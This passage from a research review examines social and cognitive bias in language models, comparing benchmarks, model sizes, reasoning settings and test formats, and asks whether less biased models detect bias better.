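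In the test, a model receives a biased text, such as "women are too emotional to lead", and a set of logical conditions for deciding whether a person could accept it. It must describe a person to whom the text is acceptable, using up to ten demographic attributes, or answer "Unknown". A second version asks for a person to whom the text is not acceptable. The prompt gives no information about anyone, so "Unknown" is the right answer to both. The score is

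share of answers that name any attribute × average number of attributes in those answers,

which is the average number of attributes per text. Lower is better.

Mothilal and colleagues ran 12 versions of eight models on 2,457 texts from five datasets of hateful or stereotyping language. They tested four of the models both with and without reasoning (or with as little as the model allowed):

| Model | Acceptable: direct → reasoning | Not acceptable: direct → reasoning |
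|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.55 → 5.33 | 2.15 → 4.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.76 → 1.42 | 1.54 → 1.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.16 → 0.02 | 1.83 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 1.16 |

Reasoning lowered the score for two models and raised it for the other two. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 named an attribute for 83% of acceptable texts instead of 98%, but when it did, it named about 6.4 attributes instead of 3.6. The larger of two Llama models scored lower on acceptable texts (0.98 at 70 billion parameters against 2.28 at 8 billion), but only because its descriptions were shorter. It described someone slightly more often than the smaller model did.

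The answers followed a social map. When models named someone who would accept a text, they tended to choose the dominant group that people usually contrast with the target:

- men, in 55% of answers about texts against women
- White people, in 55% of answers about texts against Black people
- heterosexual people, in 50% of answers about texts against LGBTQ+ people

When models named someone who would reject a text, they mostly named the group it targeted, for example in 73% of answers about texts against Muslims and 68% of those about texts against Black people.

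Unexpectedly, 44% of the answers for texts against Muslims named Muslims as the people who would accept the text, nearly three times the share that named non-Muslims. This was most common in the Llama models, but Sonnet 4.6 also did it when answering without reasoning. For texts against disabled people, Llama 3.3 70B named non-disabled people more often than disabled people as those who would reject the text. Mothilal and colleagues think the target group's name triggers such answers and the models aren't really applying the conditions. Models also gave longer descriptions for texts about Mexicans and immigrants than for texts about disabled people.

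It is debatable how much of this is bias. If men are more likely than women to agree that women are too emotional to lead, "a man" is a reasonable guess, and the prompt seems to encourage guessing by listing demographic categories. Mothilal and colleagues answer that a difference between groups doesn't justify a conclusion about an individual. When they repeated the test with two more reminders that "Unknown" was allowed, the GPT models' scores fell substantially, which suggests that part of the original score came from how those models interpreted the task. However, most models still named attributes.

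The test doesn't measure detection, since a model could name a man as the likely believer and still correctly label the sentence as biased. The answers that say Muslims accept attacks on Muslims are more worrying for a detector, because a model that assumes the target agrees with an insult might treat the insult as harmless. Nobody has yet tested whether the models that give such answers also miss more anti-Muslim texts.

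### Does a larger model show less bias?

Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases, and the effect of size is one of their main results. They write in their abstract that having more than 32 billion parameters "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases", but in their conclusion that it can reduce bias "by up to 39.5%". These are different claims, and the tables don't clearly support either. The number probably comes from the gap between the most biased model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (57.3% biased answers), and the least biased, o4-mini (17.8%), which is exactly 39.5 percentage points. That gap doesn't measure the effect of size, because o4-mini is a reasoning model and OpenAI has not published its size.

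Comparing models within one family works better. These are the percentages of biased answers for Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | All eight biases | Representativeness bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57 | 57 |
| 1.5 billion | 54 | 53 |
| 3 billion | 41 | 50 |
| 7 billion | 39 | 53 |
| 14 billion | 34 | 61 |
| 32 billion | 31 | 60 |
| 72 billion | 31 | 60 |

The overall bias rate falls by almost half as models grow to 32 billion parameters, then stops improving. Representativeness bias, which includes guessing a stranger's job from their clothes, is the closest of the eight biases to social stereotyping, and it doesn't fall at all. Across all 45 models, size explained less than 1% of the variance in representativeness bias, compared with 20% for interpretation bias, the tendency to read a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event.

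A direct test of social stereotypes provides even less evidence in favor of larger models. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing set of questions about two people. An original question might mention an old man and a young man and ask who has trouble remembering things. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the right response is "unknown". The new version replaces the name of the group with a hint, such as "Person A has wrinkles" or "Person A prays namaz".

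The bias score is 1 if a model always picks the stereotypical answer and 0 if it shows no preference or always answers "unknown". For the eight open models, the average was 0.05 when the text named the group and 0.31 when it only hinted at the group. With irrelevant hints, such as a blue pen, the models nearly always gave the right answer. The bias score was highest for caste, at 0.60.

The last column of this table is an estimate from the published averages:

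| Model | Bias score with hints | Answered "unknown" | Guesses that followed the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 36% | 68% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 0.28 | 22% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.28 | 40% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.33 | 30% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 21% | 75% |

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score, well above the much smaller Mistral and Phi. It answered "unknown" about as often as Phi did, but its guesses followed the stereotype more often. All four open models with 20 billion parameters or more, including one not in the table, followed the stereotype in about 73% to 75% of their guesses, compared with about 67% to 69% for the four smaller ones.

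One possible reason is that larger models understand the hints better. A small model that doesn't know which caste traditionally wears a sacred thread can't apply a stereotype about that caste, so it looks less biased than it would if it knew. The three closed models scored much lower (0.03 to 0.10), which suggests that training matters more than size, but Vedula and colleagues tested them on only 600 items.

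### Does reasoning reduce it?

Reasoning has reduced social bias in some models and increased it in others. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reports the clearest reduction. They tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. For one of them, they gave models a shuffled list of career and family words and asked them to attach a name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", to each. The score is 1 if every career word gets the man's name and every family word gets the woman's, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the stereotype is reversed.

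| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off and on | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer and chain of thought | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the Claude and Gemini rows compare the same model with thinking on and off. Claude's score fell by more than two thirds, while Gemini's small drop wasn't statistically significant. The GPT row compares two different models, so other differences in training could explain its drop.

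Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near bad things, such as damage, and "restore" near good ones. The models paired words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in the values that companies emphasise in safety training, rather than weakening associations in general. That would explain why the effect varies by company. But the evidence is modest, because they used only one set of non-social words, and five of the 15 social stereotypes didn't change significantly either.

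*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with ordinary chat models of the same sizes. The reasoning models were more biased on questions whose answer was "unknown". At 32 billion parameters, for example, the bias score was 5.2 out of 100 for the reasoning model and 1.0 for the chat model. Yet when Luo and colleagues suppressed the reasoning in two of the smaller reasoning models, both became less accurate and more biased, apparently because they had come to depend on reasoning even though it sometimes misled them.

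In one case, a model first concluded "unknown", then made assumptions about age and technology that led it to the stereotypical answer. Annotators read 300 reasoning traces and found that 85% repeated a stereotype as a justification and 74% added details that weren't in the text.

The two tasks may partly explain the difference. The word list has no "unknown" option, so a model that notices the stereotype can spread the names evenly. In Luo and colleagues' questions, a model that already has the right answer can only lose it by reasoning further. In Vedula and colleagues' test, chain of thought cut the average score with hints from 0.31 to 0.13 but slightly raised Phi-4-mini's. Among cognitive biases, Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning helped substantially only with framing. A model can solve a framing case such as the surgeon puzzle by putting both figures in the same form.

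### The format of the test changes the effect of size

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same material in two formats. In the isolated format, a model considers one person at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?"). In the comparative format, it must choose between people ("Who should be hired, Mary or James?"). Neither format gives enough information to justify a preference.

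Models showed far stronger preferences when they had to choose. The format also changed how bias varied with model size. This table gives the correlation between size and the strength of gender preferences for 12 models, all using chain of thought. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Benchmark | Isolated | Comparative |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.68* | 0.69* |
| RedditBias | 0.46 | 0.71* |
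| BBQ | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 0.02 | 0.82* |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | −0.35 | 0.33 |

Across all the tests, including those for race and religion, larger models had significantly stronger preferences in nine of 15 comparative tests but only one of 15 isolated tests. A researcher who used only one format could therefore conclude that size makes models more biased or that it hardly matters, depending on the format.

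Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that scaling makes comparative bias worse, but the scores measure several different things. On StereoSet and RedditBias, the "bias" was judging a reversed stereotype more unusual than the ordinary one. That judgment can reflect how common the stereotype is, without the model treating it as true. On DiscrimEvalGen, which offers people something desirable, the models mostly favoured women over men.

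Chain of thought strengthened the preferences in the comparative format. On RedditBias, one 70-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 0.82 with chain of thought and 0.05 without it, where 1 means it always favours the same side. In the isolated format, chain of thought rarely made a significant difference. Most detectors judge one text at a time, which is closer to the isolated format. The comparative results matter more when a moderator asks a model which of two replies is more hateful.

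### Is a less biased model a better detector?

A model with fewer prejudices seems likely to be better at detecting prejudice in others. A model that treats a stereotype as fact is unlikely to flag it, so removing the stereotype from the model should remove the error.

A detector has to know a stereotype to recognise it. A model that has never learned that people associate Muslims with terrorism will not show that bias, but it will also miss insinuations that depend on the association. A low bias score can therefore mean either that a model knows the stereotype but doesn't rely on it, as a detector should, or that it doesn't know the stereotype.

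A model can also get a low bias score by giving useless answers. Lin and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 in its prompt to avoid bias and stereotypes. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning articles shrank from six points to one, but the model also found fewer of the slanted articles, 7% instead of 15%. When they instead fine-tuned the model on 300 left-leaning articles, the gap fell to zero and F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but only because the model now flagged every article, including the centrist ones.

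In Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, the 70B version of Llama separated biased from neutral texts better than the 8B version when the prompt contained no examples. Whether the larger model is also less biased depends on the test. Knipper and colleagues found fewer cognitive biases in the 70B version (27% of answers against 39%), but Vedula and colleagues found more social bias in a slightly later 70B version than in the 8B one (0.39 against 0.31).

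To establish a link, a study would have to give the same models, at the same reasoning settings, several tests:

- a test of the model's own bias towards each group, using different material from the detection test
- a detection test with biased and harmless texts about each group, which counts misses and false alarms separately
- a check that the model knows the stereotypes involved

Comparing one model's results across social groups would be more convincing than comparing many models. Comparing models would not be enough, because a more capable model may do better on everything. If a model's own bias causes its errors, a model that is more biased about caste than about gender should also make more detection errors on texts about caste, after allowing for how much it knows about each. Researchers could also train a model to rely less on a particular stereotype and check whether its errors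 on that subject fall.

Lin and colleagues came closest to such a study. They measured both political lean and detection performance in five models and found no apparent relationship between the two. But they calculated the lean from the same labels as the detection scores, so the two measures weren't independent. And with only five models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so even a strong one could have gone unnoticed.
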